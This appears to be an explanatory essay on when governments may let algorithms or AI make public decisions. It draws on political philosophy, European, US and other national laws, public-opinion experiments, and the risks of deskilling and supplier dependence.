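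This requires more than publishing a formula. According to *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), Lazar holds that governments must also show that the training data are appropriate evidence, that the process is robust, and that the system can make the right decisions for the right reasons. Suppose a fraud model correctly flags a claimant because she lives on a street where investigators used to look hardest. The result is accurate, but her address was no reason to suspect her.

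In 2016 the philosopher John Danaher made a related argument about "algocracy", his name for government in which algorithms structure and constrain public decisions. He argued that legitimate procedures must let people take part in decisions and understand them, and that algorithms could prevent both even while improving the results. He modelled the argument on Estlund's objection to rule by experts. Danaher considered two responses, limiting the use of algorithms and finding ways for people to keep up with them, but doubted that either would work without sacrificing other things of value.

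Defenders of machine decisions reply that officials explain far less than these arguments assume. *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024), by the law professor Cary Coglianese, discusses examples from Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago. Police stop people in the street, and the US Supreme Court declines to hear cases, usually without giving reasons. Legislatures pass laws that change millions of lives without justifying them adequately. An AI whose stated reasons people could check, as Caputo hopes, might explain its decisions better than officials do.

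The reply is a good argument against banning machines, but it doesn't justify unexplained decisions. People object to street stops partly because the police give no reasons. Voters can remove legislators for decisions they dislike, whether or not the legislators explained them, but they can't vote software out of office.

Better technology could therefore meet Lazar's condition. His argument rules out any opaque system, even one that only approves parking permits, but it would allow a machine to sentence offenders if the community could check its reasons. Danaher's requirement that people take part is harder for a machine to satisfy, so it gives a lasting reason to keep people in elections, juries and the making of major laws.

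### Judges who could be judged

Juries are a difficult case for anyone who wants public reasons, because English and American juries usually convict without giving any. They are also the central example in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, where Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) make a different argument. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson expect machines eventually to stop making the kinds of errors that people now catch, and look for a defence of human judgment that would still hold then.

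Brennan-Marquez and Henderson argue that democratic equality requires decision-makers to be subject to the kind of decisions they make. A juror who convicts someone of theft could one day be tried for theft by a jury that includes that defendant. Jurors who know this may judge with the thought that they could have been in the defendant's place, which makes the verdict an act of self-government. Because a machine can't stand trial, they conclude that it should not judge people.

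Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, connects their argument to the rule of law, under which judges are subject to the laws they apply. But judges can be subject to a law without having any real prospect of suffering under it. A 70-year-old judge will never go to a youth prison, and a wealthy judge is very unlikely to be evicted for unpaid rent. The novelist Anatole France made a similar point when he mocked laws that forbid rich and poor alike to sleep under bridges.

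If a judge only has to be subject to the same law as the defendant, almost every human judge qualifies, but it is less clear why this should make anyone judge with more sympathy. If the judge must have a realistic chance of changing places with the defendant, many judges fail, though a jury drawn from the whole population does better. A citizen who decides whether a foreigner may stay meets neither standard, because citizens can't be deported from their own country.

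*Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* (Ebrahimi Afrouzi, 2023) offers the best reply to the argument. It accepts that role reversal is necessary while judges are human, but argues that role reversal serves substantive ends that AI judges might achieve in another way. For example, if its purpose is to stop judges from imposing punishments they would never accept for themselves, a legislature could test a machine for harshness and lower its sentences. But that would not make the verdict an act of self-government, which Brennan-Marquez and Henderson also value.

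*Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023) adds that role reversal makes mercy possible, and that mercy can't be automated even in principle. A machine could follow a rule that gives shorter sentences to offenders who are dying or have young children, but anyone who met the conditions could then claim the reduction as a right, and it would no longer be mercy in the usual sense. Huq replies that nobody is entitled to mercy, so it can't support a right to a human judge. He is right about individual entitlements, but a society may still want its courts to be able to show mercy. That is a reason to keep people in sentencing and pardons, though it has little bearing on small claims, such as a dispute over a faulty boiler.

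### Power that the people can check

The political philosopher Philip Pettit thinks that people can be unfree even if nobody interferes with them. His standard example is a slave whose master is kind and lets him do as he likes. The slave is still unfree, because everything he does depends on the master's goodwill. Pettit calls this domination, which means being subject to someone else's power to interfere without controlling that power.

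Every government interferes with people, for example by taxing them, but a government can interfere without dominating them. If you ask a friend to keep the key to your drinks cabinet and return it only at a day's notice, a friend who refuses to hand it over tonight isn't dominating you, because you control the arrangement. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit argues that a state avoids dominating its citizens if they share equally in controlling it, and if that control is effective and doesn't depend on the rulers' willingness to go along with it. His rough test is whether citizens who lose a public decision can regard the loss as bad luck rather than the work of a hostile will.

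On Pettit's theory, even an accurate and benevolent machine could dominate people, as a kind master does, if they can't change its instructions or switch it off. But the theory doesn't require a person to decide each case. A benefit claimant may be freer under a published rule that software applies than under a caseworker who can delay her payment because he dislikes her. Discretion gives officials power over individuals, and software can take that power away, which is the best reply to anyone who uses Pettit's theory against automation in general.

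The theory reserves control over the machine for people. They must choose its objective, hear the final appeal, and be able to stop using it in practice as well as in law. Engin and colleagues point out that when a system becomes too entrenched to replace, later voters have to live under it although they never agreed to depend on it.

The use of force is a special case, because rulers have always needed many people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. During the attempted Soviet coup of August 1991, members of an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup soon collapsed. An army of obedient machines would remove that check. If the machines could perfectly identify the people they were told to arrest, an unlawful order would only be easier to carry out. Pettit's theory therefore gives a strong reason to keep people who can refuse orders in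 armies and police forces.

### Is a machine a superior?

A dictator could be wise, answer every complaint and still treat the people as beneath him. Niko Kolodny, a philosopher at Berkeley, bases the case for democracy on people's claim not to be another person's inferior. He argues in *Rule Over None II* (2014) and later in *The Pecking Order* (2023) that someone stands above others if he has greater power over them and they lack an equal opportunity to influence how he uses it. Democracy avoids this by giving each citizen the same opportunity to influence political decisions. Officials still have more power than others, but they hold it in an office that citizens control as equals.

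The argument applies directly to machines only if a machine can be someone's superior. Kolodny is concerned with relations between people. A flood can destroy a farmer's house without ranking above the farmer, and a lottery that assigns school places doesn't make any pupil someone's inferior. A machine that no person controlled more than any other would seem not to make anyone an inferior either.

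Holding power is not enough to make an AI system a social superior, just as it is not enough to make a flood one. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue in *The Digital Gorilla* that some AI systems are now centres of power in their own right, and propose treating them as a fourth actor in society alongside people, the state and companies. But they describe what the systems do and explicitly avoid attributing personhood to them. The answer could change if people came to regard AI systems as beings of a higher rank whose judgment deserved deference.

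Kolodny's argument applies more clearly to the people who control the machine than to the machine itself. Suppose two towns use the same software to allocate council homes. In one, the mayor and the supplier can change its weights whenever they like, while in the other any change requires a vote of all the residents. Families might receive the same homes in both towns, but Kolodny's argument counts only against the first arrangement, because there they depend on the mayor and the supplier as inferiors depend on a superior.

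In practice someone nearly always has more influence than others over how a system works, so the argument still matters. Much like Pettit's, it reserves for people the choice of objectives and the power to change them. The two arguments give different results if nobody controls the machine. People who could never switch it off would be equals because they would all be powerless, but they would not be free on Pettit's account.

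### The case for a better machine

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Huq opposes a general right to have a person decide. He considers four possible grounds for one: accuracy, the individual's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the lack of individual consideration by machines, and wider effects on society. He concludes that none of these is sufficient. He proposes instead that individuals have an enforceable right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that protects due process, privacy and equality.

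Huq would let machines decide less than this may suggest. He includes decisions that officials make in large numbers and for which past data allow good predictions, such as welfare claims and the predictions behind bail and sentencing. He leaves out many questions that courts now settle at trial. He would also keep machines away from ethical judgments, and from cases where nothing measurable corresponds to what is being judged. For example, he would not have a machine evaluate employees if no measure tracks how well they do their jobs.

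Huq argues against adding a person partly because people who can override a system can make its decisions less consistent or add errors. Until 2005, American federal judges had to follow sentencing guidelines, which worked like a simple algorithm. After the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory, differences between judges' sentences rose sharply, and in some places almost doubled. In Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?*, Huq imagines a case where most of the parents who appeal against their children's low grades are wealthy. Reviewers might then add more errors than they removed, mostly in favour of richer families. He would rather have reviewers examine how the whole system performs and improve it.

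Huq also disputes the idea that a human decision respects people more. Someone claiming a benefit or awaiting bail may have to let a powerful stranger examine their failings for a few minutes and then rank them. The stranger may also dislike them. An impersonal machine could be less humiliating, and Huq suspects the next generation will find machine decisions ordinary. Coglianese, who largely agrees with him, thinks people may one day demand a right to them.

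Even a well-calibrated score does not settle whom to pay. In the statistician's sense, a score is well calibrated if about 10 percent of the claimants it gives a 10 percent chance of being ineligible really are ineligible. With 1,000 such claimants, refusing them all would deny support to about 900 people entitled to it, while paying them all would include about 100 who were not. The score is equally accurate either way, so somebody still has to choose. Huq's broader standard would constrain that choice, but leaving it to the machine would mean letting the machine make one of the moral judgments he excludes.

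Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. They are objecting to the common argument that machines must be an improvement because people decide so badly. Their objection is stronger against a machine that weighs an offender's remorse than against one that adds up a claimant's wages.

Coglianese also defends machine learning in government on legal grounds. *Regulating by Robot* (Coglianese and Lehr, 2017) tests its use by American agencies against the rules on delegation, due process, discrimination and transparency, and concludes that it can fit comfortably within all four. The paper rejects a categorical ban, even on systems that sometimes make key decisions themselves. Agencies do much routine work that resembles tasks machine learning has improved in business, and those that regulate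 fast, automated markets may need similar tools to keep up.

Their conclusion is about legality, which they describe as only one criterion for judging a system. A law can permit a system for which nobody is properly answerable. In a summary of their argument, they also urge agencies to preserve ways for officials to engage empathically with the public. For instance, an official could meet a claimant whom the software had refused, explain why, and help her find other support. That would meet a real need, but the official would still not be the author of the decision.

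### Where the arguments agree and part

The table applies the five arguments and Huq's position to five decisions, assuming the machine is accurate. "Person" means a person must decide, and "conditional" means a machine could decide if it met the argument's own condition, such as public reasons or democratic control. "Silent" means the argument gives little reason to prefer either. Most of these writers did not discuss all five decisions, so many entries are inferences.

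| Argument | Changing basic law | Punishing a crime | Killing in war | Refusing asylum | Refusing a benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerability | Person | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| Public reasons | Person | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Reciprocity | Person | Person | Person | Silent | Conditional |
| Freedom from domination | Person | Person | Person | Conditional | Conditional |
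| Equality | Person | Conditional | Conditional | Silent | Conditional |
| Huq's position | Person | Person, with machine predictions | Person | Person, unless outcomes become measurable | Conditional |

Agreement is strongest that humans should write basic law, such as the rules on who may vote. Every other safeguard depends on it. For example, a machine that could decide who votes would also be deciding who has the power to switch it off.

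The arguments largely support leaving decisions about punishment and war to humans, though for different reasons. Jurors can refuse to convict under a law they find cruel, so they check the state's power as well as judge someone whose place they could have been in. Killing is irreversible, and soldiers who kill can be killed or put on trial. None of this counts against a ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles, because it doesn't choose which people will die.

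Several of the arguments for a human author concern what citizens owe one another, which leaves a gap in asylum cases. Applicants have no vote, the officials who judge them will never face deportation themselves, and Lazar requires explanations to be given to the political community, which applicants are still trying to join. Yet applicants have more at stake than almost anyone else who deals with an official, because a wrong refusal can send them back to torture. Engin and colleagues avoid this gap by basing legitimacy on what governments owe to human beings, not only to citizens.

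Human judgment in asylum cases also has a bad record. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales and colleagues found that Colombian applicants in Miami's immigration court had a 5 percent chance of success before one judge and 88 percent before another. A machine could easily be more consistent. But governments rarely learn what happened to the people they sent back, and can't learn what would have happened to those they let stay if they had been sent back. Without those outcomes, nobody could show that the machine was well calibrated, so Huq's own limits point towards a human decision. Software could still show judges how far their decisions differ from their colleagues' in similar cases.

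The two sides disagree most directly about benefit refusals. Engin and colleagues place even a single welfare decision in the non-delegable core, while Huq assigns welfare to machines. Huq discusses the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was denied housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. She got the error corrected only because one conscientious person looked into it. Her case is a strong argument for human review today, but it depends on a mistake that an accurate machine would not have made.

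When the machine makes no mistakes, whether refusing a benefit needs a human author depends on whether the rules already settle the case. If a claimant earns £1,400 and the limit is £1,200, an official who signs the refusal adds no judgment of their own. Parliament chose the limit, and a minister can answer for it. But if the refusal depends on whether she can manage without help, nobody has settled the answer in advance, and the person who refuses her should be able to tell her why they thought she could.

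## Where do law and public opinion draw the line?

Germany has used a similar distinction since 2017 to decide when software may act alone. Section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act, reproduced in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, allows a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor room to assess how a legal term applies. Other laws use tests based on how the software works, what the decision does to a person, or which field of government it belongs to, so whether a benefit refusal is lawful can depend on which test applies.

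### Whether the case needs judgment

German authorities have rarely used this permission. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026), in *Germany*, name broadcasting fee notices and vehicle registration as the few practical examples. They also point out that a decision can be hard to automate even when the authority has no discretion. For example, a law may require an authority to refuse a permit if a "prevailing public interest" stands against it. Once the authority finds such an interest, it must refuse, and a court can fully review the finding, but software can't look up the public interest in a register. Some lawyers would read section 35a as excluding these cases too, although its legislative history doesn't support that reading.

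A ban on automating discretion would not have stopped Robodebt, because dividing a year's pay by 26 involves no discretion. Another German rule would have come closer, because it requires an authority that automates its decisions to consider relevant facts that a person supplies and the automated process would miss, such as the date a job ended.

German tax law is looser. Software can assess a return unless there is a reason for an official to handle it. The case goes to an official if a risk system flags it, a random check selects it, or the taxpayer writes something in a special section of the form. Bavaria's 2022 digital law drops the discretion test. It requires authorities to check their algorithms regularly and to offer non-digital advice and hearings.

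Finland's rules, in force since 1 May 2023, allow automated decisions only in cases that don't need individual consideration. According to *Automated decision-making*, a guide from Finland's Legal Register Centre, cases that don't meet the conditions for automation go to a person. Traficom, the Finnish transport and communications agency, explains that a decision must state that it was automated, and that an official handles any request for review. Before using a system, an authority must document and approve the system's rules, data and monitoring plan.

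The Finnish test lets an officer and software share the work on a single case. According to PRH, the patent and registration office, software may issue the decision if an officer has already settled the points that need consideration. If England's councils worked this way, an assessor could certify that an applicant has very considerable difficulty walking, and software could check the remaining conditions and issue the Blue Badge. Sweden goes further, and since 2018 its administrative law has given authorities a general permission to make decisions by automated procedure.

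### How the software works

French law limits which kinds of algorithm the government can use, as well as what it can use them for. In 2018 opponents of a new data protection law told the Constitutional Council that officials who let an algorithm decide would give up their duty to assess each person individually. They added that a self-learning algorithm could change its own rules, so the government would no longer know which rules it was applying.

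That June, the Council upheld the law, reasoning that authorities must define the rules and criteria in advance and can apply only the law in force. But it held that whoever is responsible for an algorithm must control how it changes and be able to explain in detail to the person affected how it worked in their case. An authority therefore can't base a decision solely on an algorithm that revises its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

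This still allows some machine learning. An office could train a model on past claims, test it, freeze it and approve it. If the model updated itself every night from new claims, the office could no longer let it decide alone. The duty to explain may be harder to meet, since freezing a deep neural network doesn't make it easier to understand.

The other French conditions protect people's ability to challenge a decision. The authority must say that it used an algorithm and disclose its main features on request. The algorithm can't decide alone if those features are secret or if it uses sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin. When someone appeals to the authority, officials can't rely only on the algorithm again. Lanna (2026) adds in *France* that public bodies must disclose the source code of their algorithms.

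An authority can avoid the strictest of these conditions by involving an official in the decision. France's rights ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits (2025), reports that questions persist about how much people actually contribute to decisions that authorities call "partially automated".

### What the decision does to a person

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to companies as well as governments. It covers decisions, such as refusing a social benefit, that rest solely on automated processing of personal data and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces the idea to a 1978 French law that barred courts from judging human behaviour by automated processing alone.

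European data protection authorities read Article 22 as a prohibition, so it protects people even if they don't object. It has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, have the person's explicit consent, or are authorised by EU or national law. Governments mostly need the last exception, so national parliaments have to decide which automated decisions to allow. Finland passed its 2023 rules partly to provide that authorisation.

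The authorities' guidelines require human involvement to be more than "a token review". On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union went further, ruling that a credit score from the German company SCHUFA is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it to refuse credit. Without this reading, the lender could say that a person had made the decision, and SCHUFA could say that it had only supplied a number.

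The ruling matters for any public office that buys risk scores, but it is difficult to apply. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report the objection that it is harder to prove that a score influenced a decision than to prove that no person was involved, so the ruling could weaken protection. In the Wisconsin bail trial, for example, the judge's decisions usually matched the recommendation, but most would have matched it anyway.

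Rijo reports that Uber was fined €825 million in 2026 over decisions covered by Article 22. The regulation lets each member state decide whether regulators can fine its public bodies, so a government that broke the same rule might face no fine.

Since 5 February 2026, Britain's version of the GDPR has generally allowed software alone to make significant decisions, which it previously prohibited. Article 22C gives the person affected the right to receive information about the decision, make representations, have a human intervene and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data. A Blue Badge application normally contains health data, so a council would probably need a stronger legal basis, such as the applicant's explicit consent, to let software alone decide it.

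Once a human is meaningfully involved, people have to rely on general public law, such as the *Tameside* duty that Samiul Huq discusses. British courts don't have to follow the SCHUFA ruling, so a score that counts as the decision itself in Germany might count only as advice in Britain.

### Fields and functions

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their use. Its high-risk list includes systems that assess eligibility for public benefits, evaluate asylum applications, or help judges research and interpret facts and law. Suppliers must manage the risks, keep logs and design each system so that people can oversee it. Public bodies must assign that oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

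These duties were due to apply to the listed uses from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028.

Listing a decision as high-risk doesn't reserve it for people. A government could let a high-risk system refuse benefits if the system met the act's requirements and another law allowed it. For courts, the act's preamble states that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". Judges can use the preamble to interpret the act, but it doesn't create a separate ban.

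The act also excludes software that only follows rules people have written, although these simple systems have done some of the worst damage. It probably would not have covered Robodebt's averaging, though Article 22 would have applied to the same calculation in Europe.

American law reserves some functions for the government. A 1998 act on federal contracting defines an inherently governmental function as one "so intimately related to the public interest" that federal employees must perform it. These functions include using discretion in applying government authority and making value judgments, but normally not gathering information or giving advice.

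This comes close to the distinction between deciding and decision support. But Congress was concerned with contractors, so an agency that ran its own software could argue that it had kept the function within government. That argument would be weaker if the agency rented a model from a company that could change it at will.

U.S. executive policy on human oversight has changed only partly with the presidency. Ferrari Zumbini writes in *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process* that the Biden administration recommended human review for high-impact decisions, while the Trump administration reduced it in the name of efficiency. But the White House budget office still instructed agencies in 2025 to provide human oversight and a way to appeal when they use high-impact AI.

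### A person in every case

Italy has the simplest rule. Its Law 132/2025 limits AI in public administration to a supporting role and leaves a person solely responsible for the decision. It also reserves for judges every decision on interpreting the law, weighing evidence and issuing rulings. *Transparency Warranties for Algorithmic Decisions in Administrative Procedures* (Iorio, 2026) describes earlier rulings in which Italy's highest administrative court welcomed automation for its efficiency but required a human official to adopt the final measure.

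Applied literally, the Italian rule requires an official's involvement even when the facts leave only one possible answer. That makes it easy to say who decided, but officials could end up signing thousands of decisions without adding anything. Estonia tries to save people's attention for harder cases. According to Ferrari Zumbini, it encourages automation but requires human intervention when an algorithm can't protect values such as privacy or the correctness of the decision. This only works if someone notices that the algorithm is failing.

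Other laws attribute automated decisions to an official or public body. Spain treats an automated act as the act of the public authority, even if no official took part. Australia's social security law treats a computer's decision as that of the department's head. Such provisions avoid the gap that the tax office's letter to Mr Pintarich exposed, but they don't ensure that anyone understands the decision. In July 2026, three years after the Robodebt Royal Commission asked for a legal framework, Australia's federal government moved to regulate automated decisions, with the attorney-general leading the work, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

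Human power to intervene in automated decisions does not always protect the public either. China's data protection law lets people reject decisions made solely by automated means, but Ferrari Zumbini found no case in which a citizen had obtained information about a public authority's algorithm through the courts. In Henan province, officials abused their power to override the health-code software by turning would-be protesters' codes from green to red, which restricted their movement.

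The table applies these tests to two refusals by a benefit office that wants software to decide alone. The entries simplify the law.

| Test | The claimant's income is above a fixed limit | The office thinks the claimant could manage without help |
|---|---|---|
| Germany's section 35a | Allowed if a legal provision permits it | Not allowed if the law leaves room for assessment |
| Finland's 2023 rules | Allowed | Allowed only after an official has settled that point |
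| French law | Allowed with disclosure and a human appeal | Also requires criteria that the office fixed in advance and can explain, and no health data |
| GDPR Article 22 | Allowed if national law authorises it with safeguards | The same, with stricter conditions for health data |
| UK Article 22C | Allowed with safeguards | The same, with stricter conditions for health data |
| EU AI Act | Outside the act if people wrote every rule | High-risk if an AI system makes the assessment |
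| Italy's Law 132/2025 | An official must decide if the office uses AI | An official must decide if the office uses AI |

### What leaders have said about human control

Promises between governments are much vaguer than these laws. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

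Burnham proposes four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks, and the public should be confident that AI serves good purposes. These are aims for a negotiation that has not yet produced an agreed text. They mainly concern control of AI systems, so a fully automated benefit office could satisfy the first guardrail if officials monitored it and could switch it off.

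The United States and China have put less in writing about military decisions than their leaders' remarks suggest. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the results of President Xi's September visit to Washington, and none of them limits what AI may decide in war. The two countries agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for AI incidents, which ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) also reported, and their militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication.

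The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. China's account, quoted in Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

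"Involved" and "under control" could mean different things. A commander who draws a zone on a map and lets drones choose targets inside it is involved in the attack, but might not know whom the drones will kill. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Presidents Biden and Xi drew a narrower but clearer line in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

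### What people accept

Lawmakers and leaders often assume the public wants a person in charge. Researchers have tested this by measuring perceived legitimacy, people's belief that a decision-maker has the right to decide.

*Algorithmic governance* (2025) asked 842 senior Finnish administrators and a representative sample of 3,245 citizens about automated decisions in child protection. It randomly varied what they read about the algorithm's transparency and human discretion over the decision. Both made the arrangement seem more legitimate, with larger effects on administrators than on citizens. A government that consulted only its officials would therefore overestimate how much these safeguards reassure the public.

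Child protection has high stakes and requires a lot of judgment, so the Finnish results can't show which of the two makes people want a human. Min Kyung Lee's *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions* (2018) compared tasks that seemed mechanical, such as scheduling, with hiring and evaluating workers, which seemed to need human skills. People read about management decisions made by either a person or an algorithm. They thought the two were about equally fair at the mechanical tasks, but considered the algorithm less fair at hiring and evaluation.

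The importance of a decision also affects whether people think an algorithm can legitimately make it. Ari Waldman and Kirsten Martin found this in *Governing algorithmic decisions* (2022), where they gave people short descriptions of public decisions that varied in importance, data, oversight and errors. Adding human oversight increased perceived legitimacy most for important decisions such as parole, policing and healthcare.

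*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), by Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia, reports two experiments in which Americans judged the fairness of legal proceedings led by a human or an AI. The descriptions varied in whether the party had a hearing and how easy the decision was to interpret. People thought human judges were fairer, but a hearing and a more interpretable decision narrowed the gap.

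People preferred human judges mainly because they believed a human would reach a more accurate result and consider the case more thoroughly. Doubts about whether a party could speak or have their perspective understood mattered less. So although a hearing makes a machine's decision more acceptable, the lack of one doesn't seem to be the main reason people prefer a human.

These experiments used different cases and scales, so nobody can rank the effects exactly. How much discretion a decision requires seems to best explain where people object to machines, while the stakes affect how much they want a human safeguard. Both reactions may depend on whether people think the machine can do the job. If so, acceptance could grow as they see machines do it well. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia ran their experiments before ChatGPT appeared, when few participants could have discussed a legal problem with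 a capable machine.

Making policy may be different, because voters expect a say in it. Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union*, ran an experiment with 572 people, who read about decisions made by EU politicians alone, by an AI alone, or by the two together. Politicians alone scored highest on input legitimacy, which depends on citizens' participation. People judged the process and its results no differently when politicians worked with AI than when they decided alone, but tended to see an AI deciding alone as illegitimate.

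Large surveys show how much the answer depends on the country and the question.

| Survey | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IE University's *European Tech Insights* (2021) | 2,769 people in 11 European countries, with comparison samples elsewhere | 51% of Europeans would replace some members of parliament with an algorithm; support was 66% in Spain and 75% in China, but 69% in the UK were opposed |
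| KPMG and the University of Melbourne's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025) | More than 48,000 people in 47 countries | 46% were willing to trust AI; 57% in emerging economies and 39% in advanced ones |

The European result may reflect people's views of politicians more than their views of algorithms. Someone who wants fewer members of parliament can choose the algorithm for that reason alone, without considering who would write its objective. The second survey asked about AI in general, and a person can trust AI to translate a letter without wanting it to decide their asylum claim.

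### What opinion can show about legitimacy

Public opinion helps governments predict whether people will use a system, obey its decisions or appeal them. It can also show that an explanation is failing. But public acceptance alone doesn't give an algorithm the right to decide, no matter how many people say in polls that they would give it seats in parliament.

People can also approve of a safeguard that doesn't work. Waldman and Martin found that human oversight made algorithmic decisions seem more legitimate even when those decisions were likely to contain significant errors. This supports Ben Green's warning that human sign-off can reassure the public without protecting anyone. An agency that judged its oversight by public approval would have little reason to check whether its reviewers caught mistakes.

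A general survey also includes very few of the people a bad system hurts. The Dutch government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents over childcare benefits, in a country of about 14 million adults. A random sample of 1,000 adults would have included two or three of those parents, so even if all of them had called the system illegitimate, the overall result would hardly have changed.

Governments could learn more by asking people about decisions they have received, and reporting the answers of refused claimants separately. Suppose an office approves 80 percent of claims, and 90 percent of successful claimants but only 30 percent of refused ones think the procedure was fair. Overall, 78 percent of claimants think it was fair, even though most of those with a reason to challenge their decision think it was unfair.

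## What changes when many decisions are delegated at once?

Laws and surveys on automated decisions usually address one decision at a time. A government could automate benefit claims, parking permits, tax returns and visa checks one by one, meet the legal requirements each time, and still find years later that it can't return the work to human staff.

The United States faced a mild version of this problem in March 2020. Lawmakers considered replacing each newly unemployed person's full wages, but settled on a flat $600 a week, partly because many states' unemployment computers were too old to calculate a different amount for each person. Congress could legally have written a more precise rule, but the states could not have applied it in time.

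### Losing the people who could take over

For more than ten years, a Finnish IT company with almost 1,000 employees used specialised software to account for fixed assets such as equipment. In 2015 it switched to a general accounting system that didn't automate this work, so its accountants had to calculate depreciation in spreadsheets. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues found in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018) that the accountants had lost some of the expertise they needed, which had been hard to see while the software was running. The accountants thought they were likely to make mistakes.

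One company can't show how common this is, and earlier findings are mixed. In several studies, auditors who had long relied on computerised decision aids lost knowledge, but a study of company-wide planning software found no loss of skill. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues suggest that skill fades mainly where software takes over manual work without giving people new mental work.

Full automation of a benefit office would come close to that case. Suppose the office has 200 caseworkers, needs 150 to run the service by hand, and stops recruiting once the software works. If 12 percent of the remaining staff leave each year, it has 136 after three years and about 56 after ten. Other offices could lend it staff in an emergency. But if every office in the country had automated at about the same time, none would have staff to spare, even if each had sensibly considered its own risk.

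The people who remain may also be unable to tell whether the software is right. *The Automated Administrative State* describes a court case in which agency officials admitted they did not know how their automated system worked. They had missed errors that the other side uncovered, and often lacked the expertise to find them. The software's vendor and the algorithm's creators could not or would not explain the system either.

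After only three years, Indiana took its welfare applications back from an automated system run by IBM. Eubanks (2013) recounts in *caseworkers vs computers* that the state broke the contract while facing a senate bill that would have put a caseworker in every township office. The state then combined online applications with decisions made in person, and IBM sued for breach of contract. Many former caseworkers could probably still do the job, which might not have been true after ten years.

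### Dependence on a few suppliers

An agency without its own experts negotiates from a weak position. If replacing a supplier would cost £30 million and the next contract would run for five years, the current supplier can raise its price by nearly £6 million a year before switching becomes cheaper.

Several products may also depend on one company's model. The British government built its own tool, Consult, to sort the public's responses to consultations, but the tool runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm*. A department can therefore own its software but have little control over the model that processes the responses.

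Admitting that an established system has failed is expensive too. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) lists the costs of audits, retraining, suspended services and possibly a whole new infrastructure. It describes agencies that unite to protect their procedures while citizens give up or protest separately, and argues that only organised public pressure can restore legitimacy. Its example is the Dutch campaign against SyRI, a system that combined government records to search for welfare fraud. In 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated human rights, and the government stopped using it.

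### Systems that feed one another

Suppose a benefit office's software wrongly flags a woman for fraud. The housing department's software uses the flag to move her down its waiting list, and a model that looks for families in difficulty counts her unstable housing as a warning sign. An official who opens her file sees three unfavourable results that support each other, although all three stem from one mistake. If the benefit office later corrects its record, the other two systems may keep scores based on the error.

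A system that bases decisions on its own past results can also perpetuate an initial imbalance. Suppose fraud is equally common in two districts, and inspectors visit 600 claimants in one and 400 in the other. They find fraud in 5 percent of visits in each, which gives 30 cases and 20. If software allocates next year's visits in proportion to the cases found, it will choose 600 and 400 again, and keep doing so. An analyst who divided the cases by the visits would immediately see that the fraud rates were equal, but someone has to make that comparison. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* warns that predictive policing systems that constantly recalibrate on their own results can entrench such patterns for years.

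### Patterns that no single appeal reveals

Appeals are a poor way to find these patterns because a tribunal hears one claimant at a time and never sees enough cases to detect them. Suppose software wrongly refuses 10 percent of eligible applicants from one group and 12 percent from another. If 50,000 eligible people in the second group apply, 1,000 of them lose support because of the difference. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, an investigator would need records of about 3,800 people from each group.

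Engin and colleagues therefore add an aggregate level to their non-delegable core, which otherwise covers single decisions that need a human author. At this level, people must stay responsible for the pattern that many decisions produce together. The main example is moderating and ranking online content. Removing one post rarely threatens anyone's fundamental rights, but millions of such decisions can narrow the range of information democratic debate relies on.

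An institution must continuously monitor the effects of these decisions across the whole affected population and have the power to correct the problems it finds, but people need not make each decision themselves. Software would search for unusual patterns, and people would judge whether they were acceptable. A parliament that reviewed these effects only once a session would learn about problems too late. Engin and colleagues point to British universities that each adopted generative AI for the national research assessment in their own way, while no body could oversee the effect across the sector.

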